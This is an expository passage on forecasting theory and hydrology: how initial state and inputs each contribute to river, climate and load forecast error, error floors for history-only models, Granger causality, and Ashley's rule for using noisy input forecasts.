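Hydrologists have measured how much river forecasts depend on the state and how much on the inputs. The state is the water stored in soil, snow and groundwater. The inputs are the weather, mainly rain and temperature, and the output is the river's flow.

*Ensemble streamflow prediction* (ESP), a method from the 1970s, runs a computer model of a river basin on observed weather up to the forecast date to estimate the basin's present state. The model then runs forward from that state several times, each time with the weather that followed the same calendar date in a different past year, so the forecasts share one state and differ in their inputs. *An ensemble approach for attribution of hydrologic prediction uncertainty* (Wood and Lettenmaier, 2008) added reverse ESP, which starts the model from the states of many different years and drives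 every run with the weather that actually followed the forecast date. Forecasters cannot use reverse ESP in practice because it requires the future weather, but it shows how much knowing that weather would improve a forecast.

They ran both methods on two basins for 1979 to 1999, forecasting six months ahead from four start dates a year, with 21 forecasts in each ensemble. The score is the mean squared error divided by that of a forecast based only on what is normal for the season. A score of 0 means a perfect forecast, and 1 means that the known information gave no improvement over the seasonal forecast. After one hour, the linear room would score 0.36 with a known state and 0.64 with known weather, counting draughts as weather. The two scores always add up to 1 in a linear system with independent parts, but they can add up to more in a real basin because the effect of rain depends on how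 wet the soil already is.

In the upper Sacramento basin in northern California, nearly all the precipitation falls in winter. For forecasts starting in late October, after the dry summer, knowing the initial state perfectly barely helped at any lead time, while knowing the future weather gave an almost perfect forecast. During the change from the wet season to the dry one, the opposite was true, and knowing the initial state gave useful forecasts for up to five months. The relative importance of the initial state and the weather therefore differs between October and April, even though the river model has the same dynamics. This doesn't happen in the linear room, because its inputs are equally variable at all times.

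The upper Rio Grande in Colorado also gets summer rain. There, even in late October, knowing the initial state greatly reduced the forecast error for up to four months, and knowing the weather became more useful only in months five and six. Wood and Lettenmaier attribute this to the summer rain, which leaves a variable amount of moisture in the soil. That moisture feeds the river in winter, while new snow stays frozen on the mountains.

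Ensemble streamflow prediction (ESP) and reverse ESP experiments compare each forecast with the model's own simulation on observed weather instead of with the measured flow. This keeps errors in the model out of the comparison, so the scores describe a simulated river. A forecaster of the real river would do worse, whether they knew the initial state or the future weather. ESP also treats the initial state as perfectly known, and reverse ESP treats it as unknown apart from the season, while actual forecasters know something in between.

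Shukla, Sheffield and colleagues (2013), in *On the sources of global land surface hydrologic predictability*, repeated the experiment for the global land surface on a half-degree grid, covering 1961 to 2007. Each ensemble had 46 members, one for every year except the target year. For total runoff, the initial state mattered most in dry and snowy regions of the Northern Hemisphere, in forecasts starting in January or October. Along the Pacific coast of the western United States, the initial state improved forecasts made on 1 April for up to six months. In humid equatorial regions, future weather mattered more than the initial state nearly all year.

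Much of this pattern follows from a ratio that Shukla and colleagues took from earlier work. It is the standard deviation of the water stored at the start divided by the standard deviation of the precipitation during the forecast period. Where the ratio is above 1, the initial state tends to matter more to the forecast than the precipitation does. As the forecast period gets longer, the total precipitation varies more and the ratio falls. The rank correlation between the map of this ratio and the map from the full experiment was generally above 0.5 for soil moisture and higher for runoff. Snow-rich areas in April are an exception, because the ratio is already high for the first month but the snow only helps to forecast soil moisture once it melts.

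The answer also depends on which variables the model includes in the state. Shukla and colleagues counted only soil moisture and snow, and found that future weather dominates in the Amazon. They discuss a study of the same basin by Paiva and colleagues, which also included water in rivers, floodplains and the ground, and found that uncertainty about the initial state dominates for up to three months. When Paiva and colleagues counted soil moisture alone, that uncertainty dominated for less than ten days. Water already travelling down a river thousands of kilometres long is like heat in the pipe. Both results can be right because, if a model omits this water, its effects on later flow are attributed to future weather.

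Yossef, Winsemius and colleagues (2013), in *Skill of a global seasonal streamflow forecasting system*, used a different hydrological model to estimate the critical lead time at 78 stations on large rivers, after which the weather matters more than the initial state. They too found that surface water and groundwater are important sources of skill in large basins. In monsoon regions, the variability of the monsoon mattered most, except where snow and ice feed the river.

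ESP and its reverse are two extremes, but a water manager usually has to choose between modest improvements, such as a better snow survey or a slightly better seasonal rain forecast. *An Efficient Approach for Estimating Streamflow Forecast Skill Elasticity* (Arnal, Wood and colleagues, 2017) describes a later method that covers the cases in between. It blends perfect knowledge with knowledge only of what is usual for the season, in nine steps for the initial state and nine for the weather. This gave 81 versions of a 30-year set of past forecasts for each of 424 American catchments. The *skill elasticity* is the gain in the quality of the flow forecast per unit of improvement in knowledge of either the initial state or the weather. The method takes millions of simulations, but Arnal and colleagues found, on 18 of the catchments, that mixing members from the four extreme forecasts is an effective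 substitute.

These experiments do not show that the future weather can be predicted. Arnal and colleagues note that the skill of precipitation forecasts drops rapidly after two weeks, and Lettenmaier (2015) considers climate forecasts to have minimal skill beyond about a month, except in a few special situations. He concludes that the initial state is in practice the main source of skill in seasonal river forecasts, even at lead times where the weather matters more. Similarly, someone forecasting the room's temperature might know that 79 per cent of the variance ten hours ahead depends on the heating but have no access to the timer.

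A river can stay predictable for longer than the rain that feeds it. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Climate Forcings and Initial Hydrological Conditions*, ran a hydrological model of the Pearl River basin in southern China on output from six weather models and compared the results at 24 stations. They used the Kling–Gupta efficiency, a score that combines correlation with errors in the mean and variability and equals 1 for a perfect forecast. The score for river flow stayed above 0.5 for 44 days, while the score for precipitation stayed above 0.2 only up to day 10. Stored water explains some of the difference, since the flow on day 20 still contains rain that fell in the first ten days and before the forecast began.

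### Do neural river models gain from recent flow?

The ESP experiments give the forecaster the initial state. A separate question is how much a river gauge (past outputs) improves a forecast that already uses a long record of past weather (past inputs). Neural networks make this easy to test, because one can train the same network with and without the flow record.

Nearing, Klotz and colleagues (2022), in *Data assimilation and autoregression for using near-real-time streamflow observations*, used daily data from 531 basins in the United States to train and test an LSTM (long short-term memory) network. This type of network carries a set of internal numbers, which serve as a learned state, from one day to the next and updates them with each day's weather. The network took 365 days of weather as input. They trained it on the years 1999 to 2008 and tested it on 1989 to 1999.

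The score was the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the observed flow, or the share of the variance that the model explains, as in the tables for the room. From the weather alone, the median NSE across basins was 0.796. Adding the previous day's flow as an input raised it to 0.879, which cuts the unexplained share by about two fifths. *Data assimilation*, which leaves the network as it is and adjusts its internal state until it reproduces the flow of the last five days, gave 0.862. This works like the correction step of the Kalman filter, but finds the correction by numerical search.

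The networks received the actual weather, not forecasts, up to and including the day whose flow they estimated, so the gain from the flow record comes entirely from a better estimate of the state. To see how long this gain lasts, Nearing and colleagues trained versions whose latest flow reading was 1, 2, 4, 8 or 10 days old. At lags of more than about five days, the accuracy was close to that of the network without any flow readings. This matches the formula, in which a correction to the state fades with each step if the system is stable. The five-day figure is an overall result for relatively small basins, none larger than 2,000 square kilometres. The flow record helped more in larger and snowier basins and less in flashy ones, where the flow rises and falls quickly.

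The flow record also reduced the proportion of missed flood peaks from 35 to 25 per cent, but forecasts of the additional peaks it helped predict tended to be late. If the weather data contain no sign of a storm, the forecaster can detect it only from the river, once the flow is rising.

A network given yesterday's flow in a basin, but trained on no data from that basin, generally did better than one trained on years of the basin's data but given no current readings. The gauge was therefore useful mostly for showing the basin's current state, and less for learning how the basin behaves.

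The gain is larger when the weather record is worse. According to Nearing and colleagues, the median NSE rose from 0.714 to 0.852 in an earlier study with similar networks, *Enhancing streamflow forecast and extracting insights using long-short term memory networks* (2019). They attribute their own smaller gain mainly to a better starting point, which came from using three weather data sets together. In the room example, the filter likewise relies more on the thermometer when the heating log is missing.

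Jamaat, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Update hydrological states or meteorological forcings?*, asked whether the error that recent flow data can correct lies in a model's hidden state or in its weather inputs. Unlike an LSTM's state, whose numbers have no assigned physical meaning, their model's state consists of five stores of water, including the snowpack and the soil. A neural network supplies the model's parameters. Before each forecast, they used the last five days of flow to correct the stores at the start of those days, the rain recorded during them, or both. Correcting both raised the median NSE one day ahead from 0.75 to 0.82. Correcting the stores was substantially more effective than correcting the rain, which added a moderate benefit at high flows. This makes sense for a system with a long memory, because the error in the stores has built up over months of slightly wrong weather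 data, and changing a single day's rain can't undo it.

Many forecasting services have no current flow readings. Ozer, Papp and colleagues (2026) built a network for this situation in *RiverFormer*. It takes 365 days of past weather, a seven-day weather forecast and 84 fixed properties of the basin, and outputs the flow for the present day and the next seven. In the formula, the past weather supplies the free response and the weather forecast supplies the forced response. They trained the network on 3,616 gauges around the world. On a common test set of 1,033 gauges, its median NSE was 0.594, against 0.537 for an LSTM trained under matched conditions. Both figures are far below the 0.88 of Nearing and colleagues, but the gap doesn't measure the value of a flow record, because the American test used actual rather than forecast weather and well-monitored basins. Within *RiverFormer*'s own test,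 the median ranged from 0.74 in Europe to 0.35 in Oceania.

The weather forecast becomes less useful as the horizon grows. *AIFL* (2026), which presents another global river model, shows this by keeping the trained network fixed and replacing only its weather input with forecasts made one to ten days ahead. The average volume of the flow stayed about right, but its timing and the overall skill got considerably worse.

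### Climate projections

Wood and Lettenmaier took the distinction between state and inputs from climate science. In 1975, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz distinguished two kinds of predictability, one that comes from knowing the initial conditions and one that comes from knowing what acts on the system from outside. Weather forecasts rely on the first kind. Small errors in the initial state of the atmosphere often grow chaotically, as in the unstable example above, so knowing that state eventually stops helping. The land surface mostly damps its anomalies instead, because wet soil drains faster and dry soil loses less water.

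Projections for the coming decades rely on the second kind of predictability, with greenhouse gas emissions as the main input. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The potential to narrow uncertainty in regional climate predictions*, divided the uncertainty of such projections into three parts. *Internal variability* is the climate's fluctuation without any change in outside influences, *scenario uncertainty* comes from not knowing future emissions, and *model uncertainty* is the disagreement between climate models given the same emissions. To separate the three, they fitted a smooth curve to each model's projection. Fluctuations around the curve represent internal variability, the spread between the models' curves represents model uncertainty, and the spread between the averages for different emission scenarios represents scenario uncertainty.

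For forecasts of regional temperature one or two decades ahead, the main sources of uncertainty are internal variability and model uncertainty. For forecasts many decades ahead, they are model uncertainty and scenario uncertainty. Internal variability matters more for smaller regions and shorter horizons. According to RealClimate (2009), a blog run by climate scientists, the different possible paths of the weather average out over time, while uncertainty about emissions grows, because next year's carbon dioxide level is much easier to predict than the level in 50 years.

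In climate forecasts, as in the room, the initial state matters first and the inputs matter later, but the timing has a different cause. The room's heating changes at random every hour, so not knowing it affects the forecast almost at once. Emissions change slowly and the gases stay in the air for a long time, so the input is nearly the same under every plausible scenario for the first decade or two. The horizon at which inputs start to dominate therefore depends on how predictable they are, as well as on how quickly the effect of the system's initial state fades.

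The forecast formula takes A, B and C as given, so it has no term for model uncertainty. The room example shows how the error from a wrong model grows. Suppose the room actually keeps 85 per cent of its excess heat per hour and the forecaster believes it keeps 80 per cent. From 20 degrees and with constant heating of 5, the forecast for the next hour is 21 and the true value is 22. After five hours, the forecast is 23.4 and the true value is 27.4. After ten, the forecast is 24.5 and the true value is 30.7. This error of 6 degrees is larger than the typical error of someone who knows neither the temperature nor the heating. The forecaster of a room would notice the mistake within a day and correct it. Climate scientists have no observations of the climate at the greenhouse gas concentrations that later decades may bring, so models that agree on the past can continue to disagree about the future.

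The relative size of each source of uncertainty also differs between variables. *The potential to narrow uncertainty in projections of regional precipitation change* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2011) applied the same approach to seasonal precipitation, averaged over decades and over regions about 2,500 km across. Internal variability was the largest source of uncertainty everywhere for the first decade, and in many regions until the third. After that, model uncertainty was generally the largest. Scenario uncertainty remained small almost everywhere, so knowing future emissions exactly would do little to narrow a regional rainfall projection.

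## The error that remains when inputs are left out

A forecaster that uses only past temperature readings has no access to the heater's timer. Xu and colleagues prove that when future inputs are independent of the past, the error of such a forecaster has a floor that neither more data nor a larger model can lower.

### The proof

Let X stand for the history, U for the inputs that act after the forecast origin, and F(X, U) for the future output. A history-only forecaster issues some forecast f(X). Write F*(X) for the average of F(X, U) over all the inputs that could follow that history. The forecast error then splits into two parts:

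F(X, U) − f(X) = [F*(X) − f(X)] + [F(X, U) − F*(X)]

The first bracket depends only on the history. The second averages to zero for every history, by the definition of F*, so the two are uncorrelated and their covariances add up. The forecaster can make the first bracket zero by choosing f = F*, but the choice of f has no effect on the second. Therefore

Cov(error) ⪰ E[ Cov( F(X, U) | X ) ]

The right-hand side is the expected conditional variance, which is how much the output still varies because of the inputs for a given history, averaged over all histories. The sign ⪰ means that the error variance is at least this large for every output and every weighted sum of outputs.

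In a linear system the future output is A X + B U. If the inputs have mean μ and covariance Σ and do not depend on X, the best forecast from history alone is A X + B μ. Its error is B(U − μ), which has covariance B Σ Bᵀ. In the heated room, B is 1 and Σ is 4, so the error variance one hour ahead is at least 4, which corresponds to a typical error of 2 degrees.

For nonlinear systems, Xu and colleagues give a formula that replaces B with the gradient of F, the sensitivity of the output to a small change in the input around its mean. They present it as a lower bound, but it is a first-order approximation and can be above or below the true floor. In one of their examples, a normally distributed input with mean 0 and variance 0.5 acts through its sine. The gradient formula gives a floor of 0.5, but the variance of the sine is (1 − e⁻¹)/2, about 0.32, so a forecaster who always predicts the average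 does better than the bound. The formula gives too low a floor when the input acts through its square, as an electric current does when it heats a wire. With the same mean and variance, the gradient at the mean is zero, so the formula gives a floor of 0, while the true floor is 0.5. The expected conditional variance gives the exact floor in both cases.

### Why long forecasts flatten

The best forecast from history alone is an average over possible futures, so it varies less than they do. If the room is at 30 degrees now, the forecasts are 29, 28.2 and 27.6 degrees for the first three hours and 25.5 for the tenth. The real temperature keeps varying as widely as before, and the lowest achievable error grows with the horizon as more unseen heating accumulates.

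Leaving out an input can also flatten the forecast of an oscillation. Suppose a series oscillates regularly at a frequency that depends on an unseen input, and the forecaster knows the frequency only to within a standard deviation of 10 per cent. The possible futures start in step but drift apart, so their average oscillates less and less. Its amplitude is 82 per cent of the true amplitude after one cycle, 45 per cent after two and 17 per cent after three. Xu and colleagues found this fading in a test on an artificial series of this kind. The best network that used only the series' history got the rhythm right, but the amplitude of its forecasts shrank as the horizon grew.

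The flat forecast has the smallest squared error available, even though it looks like a failure of the model. Far ahead, a simulated path with realistic ups and downs would have an error variance of 27.8 in the room, twice that of the flat forecast, because its ups and downs would not coincide with the real ones. A range around the average shows the variation without adding this error.

### Knowing some of the inputs

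Xu and colleagues' other main result is that, if the inputs are independent of one another, knowing input j removes exactly that input's contribution, B_j Σ_j B_jᵀ, from the floor. In their example, two inputs with variances 0.5 and 0.3 act on two separate outputs. Knowing the input with variance 0.5 removes the floor for its output and leaves the other output's floor at 0.3. So a forecaster can benefit from knowing some inputs without knowing them all.

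Their conclusion that any measurable information about the inputs reduces the uncertainty does not follow if the inputs are related. Suppose people open the windows more when the heating is strong. The heating's effect on the temperature has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the ventilation's effect has one of 4 degrees, and the correlation between the two effects is −0.5. Their combined variance is 4 + 16 − 8 = 12. If we know only the heating, the part of the ventilation's effect that the heating does not predict still has variance 16 × 0.75 = 12. Knowing the heating alone does not reduce the uncertainty, because every extra degree of warming from the heating comes with, on average, an extra degree of cooling from the ventilation. Knowing both would remove all of this variance.

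Extra information can't raise the lowest achievable forecast error, and in this example it doesn't lower it either. But a model that has to estimate the effects from data may do worse than the best possible forecast.

### Inputs that the past gives away

The value B Σ Bᵀ depends on the inputs being independent of the history, but the exact expression does not. If the past helps predict the coming inputs, Σ shrinks to the covariance of the part that the past does not predict.

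Suppose the thermometer is perfect, there are no draughts, and the heating now depends on its value an hour earlier. Its deviation from the mean of 5 is 0.9 times the previous deviation plus a new random part. If the total variance is still 4, the new part has a variance of 4 × (1 − 0.81) = 0.76. A forecaster who sees the room go from 20 to 23 degrees can work out that the heater supplied 23 − 0.8 × 20 = 7 degrees, so the expected heating for the next hour is 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 6.8. Even without a log of the heating, the floor for the one-hour forecast is 0.76, compared with 4 when each hour's heating was independent.

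This helps only for a while. At the forecast origin, the unpredictable part of the heating in the tenth hour still has a variance of 3.5, so the long-range forecast flattens much as before.

If the heater follows a fixed cycle, the error floor disappears. A timer that alternates between 3 and 7 degrees every hour has the same mean of 5 and the same variance of 4. Its deviation d from the mean obeys d(t+1) = −d(t), so d can join the temperature as a second state variable, which leaves the system with no unknown input. The enlarged system passes the observability test, since its rows are [1 0] and [0.8 1], so the forecaster can work out the timer's phase from the thermometer readings alone. The same method works for any programme that repeats every 24 hours, but it may need 24 extra state variables, and the forecaster then needs at least a full day of readings. Daylight, opening hours and the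 working week are presumably inputs of this kind to many series, and a seasonal model can capture their effects without identifying them.

In general, any input with a pattern of its own can move into the state, and only its innovation remains as an input.

Xu and colleagues argue that large forecasting models have barely improved on simple linear ones mainly because they rely on history. The proof shows that forecast error has a floor when inputs are unpredictable, but not how high that floor is for electricity demand or river flow. No theorem can settle that, because it depends on how much information about the weather and the calendar is already in the record.

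Their proof also assumes that the history shows the complete state. In an appendix they drop this assumption, and the floor gains a second term for the part of the state that the readings miss. But their calculation uses the readings at a single moment, and in an observable system earlier readings can reveal more of the state. How well they do so depends on whether the inputs are known. When the air in the brick-walled room went from 20 to 23 degrees with 5 degrees of heating, the wall had to be at 20. With 9 degrees of heating, the same two readings mean the wall was at 10. Someone who has only the thermometer log cannot tell these cases apart, so missing inputs also make the current state harder to estimate.

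### Every stationary series has a model of its own

The statistical tradition of Yule, Box and Jenkins offers a defence of history-only forecasting. Herman Wold proved that every stationary series is the sum of two parts. One is a part that its own past determines exactly, such as a fixed cycle. The other is a weighted sum of the present and past innovations. This holds however many inputs drove the system. With independent heating, the room's readings, measured from their average of 25, are

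y(t) = e(t) + 0.68 e(t−1) + 0.54 e(t−2) + 0.43 e(t−3) + …

where e is the innovation, with a variance of 6.54. The same content fits into a state-space model called the *innovations form*, which is the Kalman filter rewritten so that the innovation is its only random input:

x̂(t+1) = 0.8 x̂(t) + 5 + 0.68 e(t)

y(t) = x̂(t) + e(t)

Here x̂(t) is the forecast of the reading at time t, made an hour earlier. The original model had three sources of randomness: the heating, the draughts and the thermometer's errors. This one has only one, yet its readings have the same mean, variance and correlations, and if the noise is normal, no amount of thermometer data can distinguish the two models. *State Space Methods for Granger-Geweke Causality Measures* (2015) notes that every multivariate ARMA model (an ARIMA model without the differencing) can be written in innovations form, and every model in innovations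 form can be written as an ARMA model. In innovations form the same e(t) enters both equations, so process noise and measurement noise are perfectly correlated. Most state-space models assume that these noises are unrelated, and the 2015 paper points out that this assumption must be dropped for state-space and ARMA models to be fully equivalent.

The econometricians Zellner and Palm applied this idea to systems of economic variables that influence one another. If such a system is linear and random shocks drive it, one can often solve it for each variable separately. The result, which Jan Tinbergen had called the *final equation* of the variable, is an ARMA model in that variable alone. For the room with persistent heating, again measured from 25, it is

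y(t) = 1.7 y(t−1) − 0.72 y(t−2) + e(t) − 0.75 e(t−1) + 0.16 e(t−2)

The heating no longer appears in the equation, but it still affects the coefficients. The 1.7 is the sum of the room's 0.8 and the heater's 0.9, and the 0.72 is their product. A statistician who fits this equation to the thermometer log is therefore also modelling the heater, perhaps without knowing there is one. Wallis (1977) writes in *Multiple Time Series Analysis and Final Form Econometric Models* that one can interpret these single-variable models as a form of solution of the whole system. Solving a system this way gives all its variables the same autoregressive part (the coefficients on past values), unless common factors cancel. Wallis's procedure includes a test of this restriction, and he applied his methods to the hog cycle and to a model of the American economy that Zellner and Palm had studied.

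States can also be defined without assuming linearity. *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016), a set of online notes, describes a construction that the physicists Crutchfield and Young published in 1989 and that others found independently. The construction groups together histories that lead to the same probabilities for every future event, and each group is a state. A series of independent random values has one state, because its history does not affect its future. A series that repeats every p steps has p states, one for each phase, like the timer. These states retain all the predictive information in the past, and a forecaster can update them using only the old state and the newest observation. The construction assumes that the forecaster knows the probabilities, and estimating them from a finite record is a separate and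 harder problem.

The notes also describe a version for systems with inputs, whose states group joint histories of inputs and outputs by how the system will respond to each further input. These states contain no forecast of the inputs. For the room with persistent heating and a perfect thermometer, the input-output state is just the temperature. The history-only state also needs the latest heating, because a forecaster with no information about future inputs has to extrapolate them.

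All of this is consistent with the error floor. Wold's theorem guarantees that a best linear model using only the series' history exists, and the floor limits how accurate that model can be. The final equation for the room with persistent heating is correct, but its error variance is 4.41. Knowing the heating would reduce it to 2.37.

The guarantee also holds only while the inputs keep behaving as they did. Suppose the average heating rises from 5 to 8, so that the room settles around 40 degrees instead of 25. The equation for the room itself, x(t+1) = 0.8 x(t) + u(t) + w(t), would still be right, but the innovations form above has the old average built in, so it would forecast about 3.4 degrees too low every hour until someone refits it.

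### Granger causality

Econometricians use *Granger causality* to test whether an input's past is useful for forecasting an output. An input Granger-causes an output if the best forecast from both their pasts is more accurate than the best forecast from the output's past alone. The usual measure is the logarithm of the ratio of the error variance without the input's past to the error variance with it, so zero means that the input's past does not improve the forecast.

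One way to compute how much leaving out an input raises the forecast error is to fit two models, one with the input and one without. *Granger causality for state space models* (2015) shows how to do this with only one fitted model. The forecaster fits a model in innovations form to both series together, which gives the error variance when both records are available. Deleting the input's row from the output equation and keeping the state equation unchanged then gives a model of the output alone. This reduced model is generally not in innovations form, so the forecaster solves the equation for the filter's steady error variance again, as in the example of the room with and without a heating log. The solution gives the error variance when only the output's record is available.

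For the room with independent heating, the variances are 6.54 and 6.37, so the measure is about 0.03. The heater causes four-fifths of the variation in temperature, but its past barely improves the forecast. With a perfect thermometer, the latest reading would be the state, and the measure would be exactly zero even though the heater still affects the room.

*Relationship between Granger non-causality and graph structure of state-space representations* (2016) proves that one series does not Granger-cause another if and only if their joint model has a block-triangular form. In this form, part of the state belongs only to the second series and evolves without any information from the first. For the perfect thermometer, that part is the temperature. One way to look for feedback is to run the test in the opposite direction and see whether past temperatures help to forecast the heating.

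Granger causality is only about whether the inputs' past improves a forecast. It doesn't measure the gain from knowing their future, which in the room example is much larger than the gain from knowing their past.

### Three forecasters of the same room

The table gives the error variance of one-hour-ahead forecasts of the thermometer reading, made from three different records. It covers the room as described so far, the same room with the poor thermometer (error variance 25), and the room with persistent heating and the good thermometer.

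| Forecaster knows | Independent heating | Independent heating, poor thermometer | Persistent heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past readings | 6.54 | 34.4 | 4.41 |
| Past readings and past heating | 6.37 | 31.4 | 3.13 |
| Past readings, past heating and the coming hour's heating | 2.37 | 27.4 | 2.37 |

In the first column, the 6.54 is the sum of 4 for the coming hour's heating, 1 for draughts, 1 for the thermometer's next error and 0.54 for uncertainty about the present temperature. The log of past heating can only reduce the last of these, to 0.37. Knowing the coming hour's heating removes the 4, so a forecaster who gets the timer's schedule today but has no log of past heating would reach 2.54.

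*WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting models, compares the last two of these situations. Its standard setting gives the model past values of the target and inputs. Its *intervention-aware* setting adds the inputs' future values, so that a planner can compare forecasts under several scenarios. For the room with independent heating, adding the heater's future values reduces the error from 6.37 to 2.37, which is most of the improvement gained by recording the heater.

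Past inputs matter more in the other two columns. With the poor thermometer, 25 of each variance is the instrument's own error, which nobody can forecast. Subtracting it leaves variances of 9.4, 6.4 and 2.4 for the temperature itself. The heating log accounts for about two-fifths of the total gain, because it adds information that the thermometer is too imprecise to provide. With persistent heating, the log accounts for more than three-fifths. The latest heating is then a good guide to the next, and a forecaster without the log must infer it from readings that are also affected by draughts and thermometer errors.

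Past inputs also matter when their effects have not yet reached the readings, as with the latest push on the cart or the heat still travelling through the pipe with the three-hour delay.

With independent heating, the log's advantage also shrinks as the forecast horizon grows, and is multiplied by 0.64 with each further hour. For the poor thermometer, the log reduces error variance by 3.0 one hour ahead and by 0.5 five hours ahead, while the reduction from knowing the coming heating grows from 4 to 9.9.

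## When using inputs makes a forecast worse

Knowing the coming hour's heating exactly cuts the error variance of a one-hour forecast for the heated room from 6.37 to 2.37. But a forecaster often has only an estimate of the heating, and if that estimate is poor enough, using it gives a worse forecast than ignoring the heater.

### Known, forecast and chosen inputs

Some future inputs are known in advance, such as public holidays or a timer's schedule. Others, such as the weather, have to be forecast. Still others are decisions, such as prices, which the person making them can know or vary.

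The textbook section *Forecasting with regression* describes how a policy maker might use inputs of the last kind to compare forecasts of consumption growth under two scenarios, one where income and savings rise over the next four quarters and one where they fall. Each forecast assumes its scenario will happen, so its prediction interval leaves out any uncertainty about income and savings.

The same variable can belong to different groups depending on who is forecasting and how far ahead. A shop sets its own price for next week, but its supplier has to forecast it. *Time-Aware Prior Fitted Networks for Zero-Shot Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2026) treats prices and promotions in Walmart sales data as known future inputs, in tests that reach 28 days, 52 weeks and 24 months ahead. A retailer may well have fixed its prices for the next 28 days, but it is unlikely to have fixed them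 for the next two years.

An *ex ante* test of a forecasting method uses only the input values available at the forecast origin, so it relies on forecasts of any input not yet known. An *ex post* test uses the input values later observed. The two tests are identical for calendar inputs. For other inputs, the textbook recommends comparing the two tests' results, because the difference helps separate errors in the input forecasts from errors in the model.

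An ex post test gives only an upper bound on what an input can contribute in practice. A forecaster with the true heating values could add random errors to them to imitate someone with a poor heating forecast, so the true values are at least as useful as forecast ones to a forecaster who uses them well. A flawed model can still do better with forecast values by luck, for example if it exaggerates the effect of heating and the heating forecast is too smooth, so that the two mistakes cancel. The tests of neural river models on observed weather are ex post.

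### Ashley's rule

Write the output as y = a + b u + e, where u is the future input, with mean μ and variance σ², and e stands for everything else. A forecaster who leaves the input out in effect puts μ in its place, and the error is b(u − μ) + e. One who plugs in a forecast û of the input has the error b(u − û) + e. If e is unrelated to the input and to the error of its forecast, the mean squared errors are

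without the input: b² σ² + Var(e)

with the forecast input: b² MSE(û) + Var(e)

Plugging in the forecast therefore helps only if its mean squared error is below the variance of the input. The coefficient b does not affect whether it helps, but a stronger effect makes the gain or loss larger. In the room, the heating has variance 4. A heating forecast with a mean squared error of 3 lowers the error variance of the one-hour forecast from 6.37 to 5.37, while one with a mean squared error of 6 raises it to 8.37.

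The rule goes back to the economist Richard Ashley, whose 1983 paper *On the usefulness of macroeconomic forecasts as inputs to forecasting models* gives an example in which commercially available forecasts of an economic variable were so inaccurate that a model using only the target's own history was preferable. A forecaster has to estimate both quantities that the rule compares from a limited record, and *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (2011) provides three statistical procedures for deciding whether an input forecast satisfies the rule.

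The rule is stricter when errors in the input forecast persist. Suppose a heating forecast is wrong by the same amount every hour, while the heating itself varies independently from hour to hour. Two hours ahead, the error affects the temperature with a weight of 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, so it contributes 3.24 times its own variance. Without a heating forecast, the two unknown hours of heating contribute 4 × (0.64 + 1) = 6.56. The break-even error variance is therefore about 2 instead of 4, and it falls to 0.44 far ahead. At such long horizons, a heating forecast that is consistently wrong by one degree is worse than none.

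### Shrinking a poor input forecast

An input forecast that fails Ashley's test can still contain useful information. Suppose the heating forecast is the true value plus independent noise of variance 6. Its own variance is 4 + 6 = 10, so it swings far more widely than the heating does. The forecaster can multiply its deviation from the mean by a factor k, which leaves a mean squared error of

(1 − k)² × 4 + k² × 6

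This is smallest at k = 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.4, where it equals 1.44 + 0.96 = 2.4. If the heating forecast is 9 degrees, the forecaster should use 5 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.6. This calculation is the same as the correction step of the Kalman filter, with the input forecast treated as a very noisy measurement.

| Heating value used for the coming hour | Mean squared error of the heating value | Error variance of the one-hour forecast |
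|---|---|---|
| Average of 5 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Forecast with noise variance 3, at face value | 3 | 5.4 |
| The same, shrunk by 0.57 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Forecast with noise variance 6, at face value | 6 | 8.4 |
| The same, shrunk by 0.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| True heating | 0 | 2.4 |

Ashley (1990) gives a general version for any unbiased estimate of an unknown quantity. The best factor is t² / (1 + t²), where t is the true value divided by the estimate's standard deviation. With t² = 4/6, this is 0.4 again. The factor is always below 1, so some shrinkage always reduces the mean squared error, although t is unknown in practice.

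Not every input forecast needs shrinking, because the forecaster may already have pulled it towards the mean. For example, a heating forecast might have variance 2 and an error that is uncorrelated with it, also with variance 2. Rescaling the forecast can't reduce its mean squared error below 2, and multiplying its deviations from the mean by 0.4 would raise that error to 2.7.

A forecaster can find the right factor by training the model on archived input forecasts instead of observed inputs. If the noise variance is 6, regressing the temperature on the archived heating forecasts gives the heating a coefficient of 0.4. With the cautious forecast, the coefficient is 1. Training on the observed heating gives 1 in both cases, which is physically correct but too large for the noisy forecast. The harm in Ashley's example comes from treating a poor input forecast as if it were accurate, which is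 what happens when developers train a model on observed inputs and then run it on forecast ones.

A coefficient fitted to archived weather forecasts may not suit every horizon, because the noise variance changes with the horizon. The right factor is 0.8 when the noise variance is 1, but 0.1 when it is 36. A coefficient fitted to an old weather service's forecasts will also be too small once the service improves.

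### Electricity demand with noisy weather

*Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) tests what happens when input forecasts get worse. It covers day-ahead forecasts of hourly electricity demand on three grids, each with about three and a half years of training data and one year of test data. The inputs are mainly temperatures, plus solar and wind generation in California and the grid operator's own demand forecast in New England.

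To imitate imperfect input forecasts, they fitted an ARIMA model to each input and measured the standard deviation of its errors. They then added random noise to the true future inputs, with a standard deviation 0, 0.5, 1 or 5 times as large. New England's demand forecast was an exception, since it was already a forecast. They added the noise only at prediction time, so the models could not learn a smaller coefficient.

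The table shows the mean absolute percentage error of two neural networks. Chronos-2's developers trained it on a large collection of other series, and Kaljevic and colleagues trained it further on each grid's data. They trained TimesNet only on that grid's data.

| Grid and model | No future inputs | Exact inputs | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England, Chronos-2 | 3.23 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 2.46 | 7.29 |
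| New England, TimesNet | 4.02 | 1.91 | 1.98 | 2.19 | 5.17 |
| North American utility, Chronos-2 | 2.69 | 1.99 | 2.21 | 2.58 | 5.62 |
| North American utility, TimesNet | 3.14 | 2.24 | 2.32 | 2.47 | 5.33 |
| California, Chronos-2 | 2.55 | 2.13 | 2.32 | 2.60 | 3.75 |
| California, TimesNet | 3.08 | 2.40 | 2.43 | 2.50 | 3.72 |

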